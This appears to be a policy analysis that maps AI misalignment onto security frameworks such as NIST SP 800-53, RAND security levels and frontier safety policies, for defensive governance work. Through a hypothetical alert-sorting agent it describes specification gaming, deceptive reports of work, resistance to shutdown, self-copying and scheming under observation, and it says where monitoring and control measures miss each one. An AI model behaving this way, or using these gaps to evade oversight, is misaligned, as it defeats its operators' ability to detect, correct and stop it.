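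Google and CoSAI instead classify unwanted agent behaviour as a security risk, so a security team will come across it in its normal work and can restrict an agent before anyone knows why it misbehaved. But a record of "Rogue Actions" does not show whether the team should look for an attacker, correct a simple mistake or ask the developer to retrain the model.

Version 2 of Cisco's framework is closer to Google's approach because its main list now includes agents' own failures. Unlike Google, Cisco has separate entries for failures with and without an outside instruction, which makes its entries easier to use in a crosswalk. Someone mapping MIT's subdomain on goal conflict can link it to Goal Drift and leave out Goal Hijacking, whereas linking it to Google's Rogue Actions would also include every prompt injection. Google's single entry is more practical in the first hour of an incident, because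 responders can cut off an agent's access without first deciding whether it was hijacked.

Neither approach settles who is responsible for the work. Cisco's *The Domains and Organizational Functions of AI Security* lists "Securing AI" and "AI Safety" as separate domains that typically have different owners within a company. If a security team finds an agent gaming its metric, the team can revoke the agent's permissions, but the customer service department may own the metric and an outside supplier may own the model.

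## NIST's security controls applied to alignment failures

After a security team classifies an incident as "Rogue Actions" or "Goal Drift", it still has to choose safeguards. American teams usually take them from NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that NIST is now adapting to AI. These controls can limit a misaligned agent's access and help people stop it, but they do little to determine what goals the agent is pursuing. In January 2026, NIST asked the public about the security of agents that pursue misaligned objectives.

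### Controls, baselines and overlays

Every control in SP 800-53 has a code made up of its family and number. AC-6, the sixth control in the access control family, covers least privilege, the principle that users and programs should have only the access their tasks require. A control consists of a requirement, often with blanks for the organisation to fill in, and a discussion that explains it. Enhancements add to a control and carry a second number, so SI-4(2) adds automated real-time monitoring to SI-4, the system monitoring control.

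NIST also publishes baselines, which are ready-made selections of controls for systems whose failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay can go further by modifying the controls it selects, adding guidance and filling in values the controls leave blank. NIST offers overlays to organisations as an optional starting point.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026), an outline of the first AI overlay, tailors RA-5, the vulnerability scanning control, to AI systems. The catalogue leaves the frequency of scans blank. The outline calls for scans when the organisation deploys an AI system, after any significant change to the model or its pipeline, and at intervals that depend on the risk. It also advises on adapting scanning tools to machine learning software, some of which changes often.

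### How NIST builds the AI overlays

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026), the project's main page, took its present name in October 2026 because of the federal renaming order. It lists five use cases:

- using or adapting a generative assistant
- using predictive AI, for example to screen job applicants
- using a single agent
- using several agents that work together
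- developing AI

In all five, NIST's stated aim is to protect "the confidentiality, integrity, and availability of information and users".

The project is behind schedule. NIST first hoped to publish a draft of one overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved the date to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. On October 20, the project page still listed the January outline as the newest draft. The overlay for agents is last in the planned order, and NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

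NIST builds each overlay in three steps. Staff first link the attacks in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning to SP 800-53 controls, then note which of these controls an organisation should already have under the moderate baseline, and finally adapt the controls to the use case. The outline does this for 11 controls and names 48 further candidates. Six of the 11 are not in the moderate baseline, so a company that follows the overlay would gain protection it might not already have.

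Each of the 11 controls is labeled with the code of at least one attack, so the mappers have no starting point for a failure that doesn't involve an attacker. PromptRiskDB has the same weakness because it linked safeguards to risks only through attack techniques.

The discussions of some controls still cover accidents. In CM-4, on analysing the impact of changes, NIST warns that a minor configuration change could introduce bias or make a model less accurate. In SC-5(3), on attacks that overwhelm a service, it warns that a model could overload itself through uncontrolled updates. NIST could add reward hacking to the agent overlay in the same way, but it would have to identify the problem independently because the list of attacks does not include it.

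### The Cyber AI Profile

The draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), also known as the Cyber AI Profile or NIST IR 8596, is more general than the overlays. It applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. That framework describes the outcomes of a good security programme in 106 subcategories under six functions: GOVERN, IDENTIFY, PROTECT, DETECT, RESPOND and RECOVER.

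For each subcategory, Megas and colleagues suggest a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Where AI changes nothing, they write that standard cybersecurity practices apply. Their draft does not cover considerations beyond cybersecurity.

The comment period ended in January 2026, and NIST held working sessions on the draft in April and May. NIST has renamed the project's page *Cyber SI Profile* and lists the status there as "Reviewing Comments".

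Neither "misalignment" nor "loss of control" appears in the draft's introduction or in its tables for the first four functions. "Deception" appears once, in a remark about attacks that use AI. The closest passages are these:

| Subcategory | Advice | Nearest alignment concept |
|---|---|---|
| ID.RA-03, threats | Consider the uncertainties of autonomous behaviour, and unexpected output when inputs differ from the training data | Goal misgeneralisation |
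| ID.IM-01, evaluations | Choose metrics that closely match the organisation's goals | Specification gaming |
| PR.PS-04, logs | Consider protecting logs from tampering | Deception |
| ID.IM-04, incident plans | Include procedures for containment, such as disabling a model's autonomy | Resistance to shutdown |
| PR.IR-01, networks | Restrict the networks that an agent can reach | Self-copying |

Each match is partial. The example of autonomous behaviour under ID.RA-03 is a system that someone manipulates into running code, which again involves an attacker. The advice on metrics covers measuring a model's performance, and a model that games its metric would score well. Disabling autonomy has priority 3, which Megas and colleagues describe as generally important but less urgent.

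Another entry, GV.RR-02, would have an organisation make a person responsible for an AI system's actions. This partly answers the question of ownership that Cisco and Google leave open, but the draft does not specify whether that person should come from the security team or the department that uses the agent.

Each subcategory also lists SP 800-53 controls, which Megas and colleagues took unchanged from NIST's existing crosswalk between the two documents. That crosswalk covers information systems in general, so a listed control wasn't necessarily chosen for AI. For example, ID.RA-03 lists PM-12, on insider threat programmes. PM-12 suits an agent that misuses its access, but NIST had linked it to ID.RA-03 before considering agents.

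### Misaligned objectives in a NIST request

About three weeks after the draft Profile appeared, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked for advice on securing agents. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) sets aside the flaws that agents share with other software and describes three kinds of risk that come from the model:

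- attacks through data, either in training or in use
- models in which somebody has planted a backdoor
- uncompromised models whose behaviour threatens confidentiality, availability or integrity anyway

The examples of the third kind are models that "exhibit specification gaming or otherwise pursue misaligned objectives". NIST added in its announcement that such models may harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". NIST had dropped mis-specified goals from the Generative AI Profile in July 2024, but named them in a security document eighteen months later.

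The third category still covers only part of misalignment. An agent that deletes a live database to meet a storage target has harmed availability, so it belongs there. An assistant that flatters its user into a ruinous business plan falls outside the category, because it hasn't revealed secrets, changed records or interrupted a service. CAISI also asked only about agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. The category can also include a model that makes mistakes without being misaligned. In a set theory mapping, the category and misalignment would therefore intersect.

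Replies to the request for information suggest where new controls might come from. The Technology Policy Institute (2026), a think tank, reviewed the filings and found that the most common position was to extend existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade groups wanted NIST to add overlays or profiles for agents to documents such as SP 800-53 and the AI RMF. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports wide agreement that basic security principles remain relevant but need adaptation.

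Extending SP 800-53 is sensible because many companies already use its controls and have people who check them. But if NIST uses its current method, the new overlay will start from a list of attacks, and the third category does not consist of attacks.

### Six controls and what they assume

With no agent overlay available, there is no official mapping from alignment failures to SP 800-53. The pairings below are an independent interpretation of the controls, not NIST's. They use six:

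| Control | What it requires | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AC-6, least privilege | Access to no more than a task requires | Somebody can determine in advance what the task requires |
| AU-6, audit record review | Regular review of logs for inappropriate or unusual activity | The logs are accurate, and misconduct stands out in them |
| SI-4, system monitoring | Detection of attacks and unauthorised use | Harmful use is unauthorised or resembles an attack |
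| PM-12, insider threat programme | A team from several disciplines that handles insider incidents | The insider is a person, whose conduct at work offers clues |
| SI-17, fail-safe procedures | A prepared response to each listed failure, such as alerting an operator or shutting down a process | Somebody has listed the failure and can tell when it occurs |
| SC-7(10), preventing exfiltration | Barriers that keep information from leaving | The information has to cross a boundary that the organisation controls |

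NIST's January outline adapts AC-6, SC-7(10) and SI-4(2) to predictive AI and lists AU-6, SI-4 and SI-17 as candidates. It does not list PM-12, but the omission may not be significant, because NIST assumes that the overlay's users already have an organisation-wide security programme.

Suppose a company gives an agent the job of sorting security alerts. The agent can read logs, close alerts and disconnect a computer from the network. The company scores it on how few false alarms reach the staff, and Megas and colleagues do suggest fewer false alarms as a goal for AI in security work. The agent could then fail in five ways:

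| Failure | What the agent does | Nearest controls |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Closes real alerts as false alarms to improve its score | AU-6, SI-4 |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Empties the queue during a major attack, because it learned to value an empty queue | SI-17, SI-4(2) |
| Deception | Reports that it examined alerts it had skipped | AU-6, PM-12 |
| Resistance to shutdown | Acts to keep running after an order to stop | SI-17, AC-6 |
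| Self-copying | Places a copy of itself on another server | SC-7(10), AC-6, SI-4 |

### The five failures in turn

Least privilege does not prevent the specification gaming, because the agent needs permission to close alerts to do its job. Monitoring would show a sudden jump in closed alerts, but the company wanted fewer alerts and might mistake the jump for success. Audit review is more useful if reviewers re-examine a sample of closed alerts instead of relying on the score.

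Megas and colleagues come closer than SP 800-53 here. They advise organisations to check regularly whether AI defences reduce false alarms without missing real attacks, which means comparing the score with its purpose. But none of the six controls requires anyone to ask, before the agent starts work, how it could score well while doing the job badly.

Goal misgeneralisation is harder to notice because the agent works properly at first. The queue was short during training, so an agent that had learned to empty it behaved just like one that had learned to find intruders. The difference appears only when thousands of alerts arrive at once. A fail-safe procedure would help if it listed "far more alerts than usual" as a failure and had people take over the queue when that happened. NIST's version of SI-4(2) for predictive AI also calls for tools that detect activity outside the established limits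 for a model's responses.

The impact analysis in CM-4 would probably not help, since the change came from attackers sending more traffic, not from the company. Conditions that nobody thought to list remain uncovered. Monitoring also can't show which goal the agent learned while both goals lead to the same behaviour.

The controls deal fairly well with deception about actions. If the agent reports that it read a file, the file server's own log can show that it did not. Another control, AU-9, protects logs from unauthorised changes, and Megas and colleagues recommend giving each AI system its own identity so that people can trace its actions. A company that does both doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what it did.

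NIST's controls still do not cover deception about aims. The log records that the agent closed an alert, but not whether it did so because it judged the alert harmless or because it wanted a better score. A scheming model that behaves well whenever it might be under review leaves accurate logs with nothing unusual in them. An insider threat team could investigate after the first suspicious event, but PM-12 gives the team no method for finding a hidden aim in a model.

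SI-17, the control for fail-safe procedures, has the right response to resistance to shutdown but was written for a different kind of failure. NIST's example is a loss of communication between parts of a system. An engineer can test the procedure for a broken cable once and trust it for some time. A single test is less reliable for an agent, which may react to the procedure. Least privilege addresses this problem if the company applies it to the off switch and gives the agent no access to whatever stops it.

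SP 800-53's control for a physical off switch, PE-10, requires a way to cut the power in an emergency and protection of the switch against unauthorised activation. In an ordinary data centre, the main worry is that someone will press the switch without permission. With an agent that resists shutdown, the company also has to worry that the switch will not work, which PE-10 does not mention. None of these controls covers managers who leave a faulty agent running because the business depends on it, a danger that MIRI raised with NIST in 2024.

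Self-copying fits NIST's controls best, because barriers against exfiltration apply to the model itself as well as to a thief. In the January outline, NIST discusses SC-7(10) only as a defense against attackers who extract information, but the protection doesn't depend on who moves the data. A copy made inside the company's own network may not cross a monitored boundary. In that case, the inventory of system components in CM-8 is more useful because it can reveal software that nobody installed on purpose.

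SP 800-53 does not cover what happens once a copy of the model is running elsewhere. An organisation can apply the catalogue's controls to its own systems and, through contracts, to its suppliers' systems, but it cannot use them to switch off a copy on an unrelated party's server.

### Whether controls work whatever the motive

Security teams have a good argument that these gaps matter little, because access limits don't depend on anyone's intentions. A server that blocks the deletion of backups stops a thief, a confused employee and a misaligned agent alike. Since nobody can yet read a model's aims reliably, a safeguard that works without knowing them has an advantage over one that depends on identifying them correctly.

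Many companies have not taken even this step. M3AAWG, an industry group that fights online abuse, told NIST that its members see deployments with far too much access and too little containment. It recommended running every agent in a constrained environment with limited capabilities. This would reduce the damage from all five failures, and a company could start before there is an agreed definition of misalignment.

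The argument is strongest for self-copying, where the agent needs access that its job doesn't require. It is much weaker when the agent does harm through permitted actions, because the company can't revoke permission to close alerts if the agent's job is to close them. NHI Mgmt Group's *NIST's AI security initiative shows where agent governance breaks* makes the related objection that least privilege assumes somebody can define the purpose of access when granting it, which isn't true for agents.

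That overstates the problem for an agent with one narrow task, whose purpose is easy to write down. The alert agent has such a task and still fails, because its permissions determine which actions it may take but not why it takes them. One could call its false labels a breach of integrity, since US federal law defines integrity as protection against "improper" changes to information. But an access system checks only whether the agent may change a label, so somebody has to look at the alert to catch an improper change.

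The company could require a person to approve the closure of every serious alert. This would work whatever the agent's motive, but it would take up some of the time the agent was meant to save. The person may also rely on the agent's own account of the alert. The approvals in OWASP's lists share this second weakness.

Separate logs solve part of this problem, but Megas and colleagues also encourage security teams to let AI summarise alerts, draft incident reports and organise evidence, with human analysts reviewing the results. That review is weak if analysts check a report only against evidence that the same system selected. Megas and colleagues also mention teams of agents that check one another's work. This helps against random errors, but agents built on the same model could share the same fault.

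A third weakness is that most of the controls apply to a system that is already running, while some failures begin in training. Some controls do apply earlier. In the January outline, NIST uses SA-15(1) to set quality metrics that a model should meet before deployment, and Megas and colleagues advise buyers to make sure that a supplier's training methods and data are open to inspection. The metrics include resilience against known types of attack, but a model with a badly chosen goal could still meet them.

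After an incident, a security team usually restores the last good version of the software. This remedy may also fail when the fault came from training, because every version the team has may contain it. Megas and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for weaknesses that earlier models share, and note that creating a new model without the weakness may not be simple.

The argument therefore justifies strict limits on every agent, but it does not make the gap harmless. Limits reduce the damage a misaligned agent can do, but they don't reveal or correct the misalignment. Motive also matters after an incident. If the alert agent misunderstood its instructions, the company can rewrite them and watch for improvement, but if it was hiding its aims, good behaviour under observation is weak evidence that the problem has gone.

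It is also unclear how long the limits will remain effective. CAISI asked respondents whether the effectiveness of controls changes with a model's capability. A restriction may work less well on a stronger agent than on a weak one, so a company that tested its controls on an earlier model has reason to test them again on a more capable one.

### The model as an insider

Defences against outsiders don't stop a malicious employee, who has a valid password, a reason to be in the building and some knowledge of where the valuable data are. Security teams already run insider threat programmes to deal with such people.

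The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, applied the idea to agents in its reply to NIST. It described a "synthetic insider threat", in which an agent with legitimate access pursues misaligned objectives inside the security perimeter and conventional detection misses it. Detection would not miss every such agent, because the monitoring that Megas and colleagues recommend, for unexpected file writes and calls to other software, would expose some of them. It would miss the alert agent, whose every action is part of its job.

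The institute also pointed out that agents often hold long-lasting credentials with broad access, which nobody automatically revokes if the agent starts to behave strangely. A company would rarely leave a suspected employee's access in place, and by analogy, automatic revocation would be a useful safeguard for agents.

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar case. According to The Next Web, he argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it mid-task. The second demand is stronger than SI-17, which covers only failures listed in advance. Besides making mistakes or being compromised, an insider may have aims that conflict with the company's, which corresponds to goal conflict. The ability to stop a model would help in all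 three cases, provided that somebody notices the problem in time.

The first problem with the analogy is the lack of comparable evidence. In its discussion of PM-12, NIST recommends using personnel records because conflicts with colleagues and repeated disgruntled behaviour often precede insider crimes. An agent has no such record. A company can ask the developer for test results instead, but these are more like a job interview than years of observation at work.

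Deterrence also works differently for AI agents. Most employees with a grudge don't sabotage their employer, partly because they could lose their income or go to prison. A company can't threaten an agent with either. It can threaten to switch the agent off, but that could give an agent that resists shutdown a reason to misbehave.

The most serious difference between employees and AI agents is that many agents can run on the same model. Companies divide sensitive work between two employees because two people are unlikely to have the same dishonest plan, but two agents running on the same model might well share one. A company that assigned both duties to copies of one model would satisfy the separation-of-duties control in SP 800-53 (AC-5) but gain little from it. Replacing a bad agent is also less effective than dismissing a bad employee, because another agent from the same supplier may have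 the same problem.

Other differences favour the company. It can record everything an agent does, which would be intrusive and often illegal with staff. It can also test the agent on the same situation a thousand times with small changes, and pause it overnight without paying compensation. An insider threat team would miss these opportunities if it only copied its procedures for people. For the alert agent, the team could mix old alerts with known answers into the queue each day and count how many of those known to be real threats the agent closes. This would reveal the specification gaming within days, whatever its cause, unless the agent learned to recognise the old alerts.

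## Capability thresholds matched to security levels

Developers of the most capable models decide how strongly to guard them partly by testing what the models can do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company promises once a model has them. Some capability thresholds are matched to a security level, which specifies the attackers who should be unable to steal the model's weights. A security team can map such a level onto SP 800-53 fairly easily. The mapping is much weaker for thresholds about a model's own conduct, because protecting the weights from theft doesn't show how the model will behave.

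### How a frontier safety framework works

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and a company published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy.

A developer describes a capability and tests its models for it. The developer promises to apply safeguards if a model has the capability or if tests can't rule it out. Deployment safeguards, such as filters, stop users from getting dangerous help. Security safeguards protect the weights, because a thief could run the model without filters.

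OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a "Critical" one could open new routes. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

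Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In April 2026 it added an earlier warning stage, Tracked Capability Levels. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, these levels trigger a proportionate assessment when a risk is significant but not yet critical.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead lists safeguards for each threshold in two columns. One covers what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the other covers what it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. A crosswalk needs to record which column each safeguard came from.

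### RAND's five security levels

Most of the vocabulary for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attack a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
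| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable of these organisations in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

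Each security level describes an outcome, so two developers could reach SL3 with different controls. The levels also cover only the theft of model weights, so a developer at SL5 could still sell customers access to a deceptive model.

The attacker budgets may soon be out of date. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly dangerous. If a good model lets one hacker do the work of ten, defences that stopped a $10,000 operation in 2024 may not stop an operation with the same budget today.

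### What each threshold triggers

The table compares the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework. Google DeepMind set its levels for AI research in 2025, and its main changes in 2026 concerned other thresholds.

| Threshold | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | ASL-3 protections. For novel weapons, it also recommends roughly SL4 to the industry | Controls that meet OpenAI's own "High" standard | SL2+ |
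| Cyberattack | No separate threshold | "High" controls, plus safeguards against misalignment | SL2+ |
| Automated AI research | A list of security and alignment projects, with no level. It recommends roughly SL4 to the industry | "High" controls | SL3 for acceleration, SL4 for full automation |
| Misalignment or loss of control | No level. It reports on the risk and expects to argue that sabotage will not happen | No threshold. Several related topics are research areas | No level. Reviews consider whether a model might resist control |

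The labels are easy to misread. ASL-3 is the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which include filters against misuse as well as security, so it isn't a version of RAND's SL3. Its security standard also excludes sophisticated insiders, whereas SL3 covers insiders. "SL2+" adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, the attackers SL3 addresses, so it is a bigger step up from SL2 than the label suggests. The crosswalk relationship "intersects with" would suit both pairs. OpenAI's "High" is even harder to map because it is both a capability level and a standard of protection, and it has no RAND number.

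*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, points out that cybersecurity is OpenAI's only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. This makes some sense, because a model that can break into other companies' servers may also be able to escape from its developer's. But a model that is bad at hacking could still deceive its developers, and no threshold would then trigger those safeguards.

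The same review notes that OpenAI had not worked out what to do about Critical capabilities. This became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then an upcoming model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type and began preparing another version of the framework. OpenAI also tightened ordinary security controls (sandboxes, network access and permissions) across its research systems to keep models contained, because an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a cyber test.

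### One threshold followed to SP 800-53

Anthropic's first weapons threshold covers models that significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The company promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for these models.

The security part of ASL-3 assumes attackers such as criminal hackers, terrorist groups and corporate spies. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from this group. It reasoned that the threat ASL-3 addresses involves many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a widely shared jailbreak than from theft, and that few employees could steal the weights. So even for the capability threshold that best fits its security level, protecting the weights addresses the less likely route to misuse.

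Anthropic published a non-binding outline of its planned ASL-3 security controls in October 2024. The outline does not include SP 800-53 codes, so the pairings below come from an independent reading of the two documents.

| Planned measure | SP 800-53 families |
|---|---|
| Temporary access to weights, with a second person's approval and a hardware key | Access control (AC); identification and authentication (IA) |
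| Training on insider risk, and a programme for reporting it | Awareness and training (AT); programme management (PM) |
| An inventory of software, and a rule that only approved programs may run | Configuration management (CM) |
| Scans of outside software, records of its origin, and hardware from vetted manufacturers | Supply chain risk management (SR); risk assessment (RA) |
| Central logs and automatic alerts about access to weights | Audit and accountability (AU); system and information integrity (SI) |
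| Decoys, including fake model weights | System and communications protection (SC) |
| Sweeps for hidden listening devices and intruders | Physical and environmental protection (PE); risk assessment (RA) |
| Simulated attacks by outside experts | Assessment, authorisation and monitoring (CA) |

Theft of weights therefore maps well. Every measure fits naturally into the existing families, and together the measures use 12 of the 20. Anthropic lists the decoys under "Deception technology", using "deception" in its security sense.

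The chain loses information, though. An auditor who sees only "access control" at the end can't tell that the purpose was to keep criminals from obtaining a model that can give weapons advice. The control families also don't show how strong the protection is. If a later model could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen, Anthropic's recommendation to the industry would rise to roughly SL4, but the list of families might not change. Instead, the developer would change individual controls and how strictly it applies them, such as whether two people or five can approve access.

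### The Security Level 5 standard

The most detailed published work on this mapping starts from the top of RAND's scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines requirements for data centres that could plausibly withstand the world's most capable state hackers. It is connected with a task force of more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, chip suppliers and people from national security. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes the group's aim as a technical roadmap and a standard that cover cyber, physical, insider and supply chain security.

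The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an overlay on SP 800-53. Its June 2026 update has 43 controls in 10 families and aims for protection by 2028 or 2029. The update concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff because developers have to plan these years ahead.

The related *SL5 Control Catalog* starts from IL6, the US defence department's standard for cloud providers that handle secret information. IL6 builds on SP 800-53. The catalog changes the selection of controls and adds new ones. It has a baseline and optional overlays for further security needs.

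*Security Architecture*, a part of the standard, describes "weight enclaves", which are sealed-off zones, each within one facility. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave per second, so a thief who gets past every other defence still can't extract the weights quickly. Larger transfers require encrypted physical media.

As a hypothetical example, if the weights take up 2 terabytes and the link passes 1 megabyte per second, copying them takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. The bandwidth limit slows a model that copies itself as much as it slows a spy, but it doesn't prevent sabotage. A misaligned model might be able to sabotage its successor's training by altering only a few kilobytes of code, which may never leave the enclave.

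The architecture does account for this second kind of danger. It applies different parts of a US directive on secure buildings depending on whether a developer is worried only about theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also about threats such as sabotage and the model's autonomy. The standard is therefore mainly about theft, with autonomy as an addition. A company that reports "SL5" would also need to say which threats it planned for.

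### NIST's overlay for AI developers

NIST's planned overlay for organisations that develop AI is less ambitious than the work on SL5, but it will be the closest official counterpart. NIST lists model weights, training data and test data among the components that the overlay series addresses. The overlays will draw on NIST's guide to secure software development for generative AI and its draft on managing the misuse of powerful models.

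The draft on misuse could supply the reason for protecting weights. An overlay based only on attacks would not distinguish the theft of a harmless translation model from the theft of a model that can advise on weapons.

However, the two projects start from very different baselines. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) builds on the moderate baseline and invites comments on that choice. Moderate controls suit a company that screens job applicants. The SL5 catalogue starts with protections for secret government data and adds stricter ones. A developer that meets only NIST's assumed baseline should not record this as "equal" to any of the higher RAND levels.

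MITRE's *SAFE-AI* is another way to select controls that combines NIST's standards with the threats in ATLAS. Security staff use it to identify AI-specific threats systematically and choose controls in proportion to the risk. Because the threats come from ATLAS, SAFE-AI is as hard to apply to a misalignment threshold as PromptRiskDB.

### Thresholds about the model's own conduct

Anthropic's misalignment threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to act autonomously and covertly. The concern is that such a system could commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. For now, the threshold mostly applies to models used inside AI companies, where they could influence how their successors are trained and the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

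Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that this will not happen. Early on, the argument can rest mainly on what the model is unable to do. As models improve, it will probably have to combine several kinds of support:

| Support for the argument | Counterpart in SP 800-53 |
|---|---|
| Compartments, restrictions and code review that limit the chances for sabotage | Good: access control, configuration management |
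| Monitoring or restriction of the model's use inside the company | Good: audit and accountability, system monitoring |
| Tests that show the model can't carry out irreversible sabotage | Weak: the catalogue has controls for testing systems, but not for testing this ability |
| Evidence that the model is not inclined to deceive, manipulate or sabotage | None |

SL4 would not help with the last two rows. Meeting it would show that a foreign intelligence service probably can't steal the model, whether the model is honest or scheming. Anthropic made nearly the same point in 2025 when it explained why its standard for AI research could exclude some insiders. The threats there "generally do not depend on model weight theft" and instead involve AI systems that sabotage the company from within.

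Better security can still support the argument indirectly. If outsiders can't alter the weights or the training data, a developer has fewer explanations to check when a model behaves strangely. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, says that losing control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, but does not list protecting weights among these factors.

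The other two companies also separate conduct from security. OpenAI's framework lists "Undermining Safeguards", "Sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance in tests) and "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" as areas where it is still developing threat models and tests. But the company's newer compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has risk tiers for loss of control, in a separate chapter from security. Google DeepMind extended its reviews in 2025 to cases where models may resist human shutdown or control, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025).

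The threshold for automated AI research needs both kinds of safeguard. Anthropic's recommendation has three parts. First, no outsider, even one backed by a leading state, should gain much ability to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Second, insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive, should not gain that ability either. Third, developers should show that the model has no dangerous goals or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. Only the first part leads to SL4, so a crosswalk that links the threshold only to SL4 would wrongly suggest that the other two are covered.

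The third part is also difficult because, by the time AI does much of a company's research, it may also write much of the analysis of its own risks. Anthropic therefore asks for very high standards of evidence and a careful check of whether AI systems have manipulated that evidence. The closest control in SP 800-53 protects logs against tampering, but it can't show that an honest analyst wrote them.

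### What the law requires

The European and Californian rules require protection of model weights, but neither prescribes a RAND security level. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with both sets of rules.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity. Developers may sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories define a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders, and takes into account the model's present and expected capabilities. They then adopt measures to meet the goal. The duty ends once a developer releases the weights publicly or securely deletes them, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one that anybody can download.

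Under California's SB 53, developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train the most computing-intensive models must publish a framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe their cybersecurity practices for securing unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". The law lets each developer decide how strong these practices should be.

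| | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What a developer must do | Name the attackers and adopt measures that stop them | Describe its practices and follow them |
| Tied to capability? | Yes, through the security goal | Not directly |
| Model that copies its own weights | Covered under insider threats | Arguably covered, if a model counts as an "internal party" |

The EU code is unusually clear in treating AI models as potential insider threats. Its measures against insiders also address models that exfiltrate themselves or commit sabotage. These measures include sandboxes, which map easily to SP 800-53.

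### Should security depend on capability?

The main argument for tying security levels to capability thresholds is that the strongest security is too burdensome to require for every model. Defences against state hackers need special buildings, slow down researchers and make hiring harder, so demanding them for a model weaker than ones anyone can download for free would be wasteful. A threshold also commits a company to safeguards before it has a profitable model waiting for release. Anthropic counts the resulting pressure to get safeguards ready in time among the successes of its earlier policies.

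The main argument against matching security levels to capability thresholds is timing. A company can discover a new capability in a week of testing, but a secure facility takes much longer to build. The SL5 standard asks developers to begin preparing now for 2028 or 2029. If AI research speeds up, capabilities will arrive sooner, but secure facilities will still take as long to build. Google DeepMind's tracked levels reduce this problem for security measures that take months. For measures that take years, developers would have to start work based on a forecast of capability instead of a test result.

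Developers also have trouble telling when they have crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed its threshold for AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like. It has since revised the threshold's definition more than once. An unclear threshold makes it easier for a company under commercial pressure to conclude that it has not crossed it.

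Another objection is that if one developer pauses to secure its weights while the rest carry on, the least careful company sets the pace and the world may be no safer. Anthropic gives this as its reason for moving the more demanding safeguards into recommendations. The argument is stronger against pausing than against security. Stealing the second-best model is less useful to a thief who wants the best one, so protecting the leading model has some value even if no other developer does the same.

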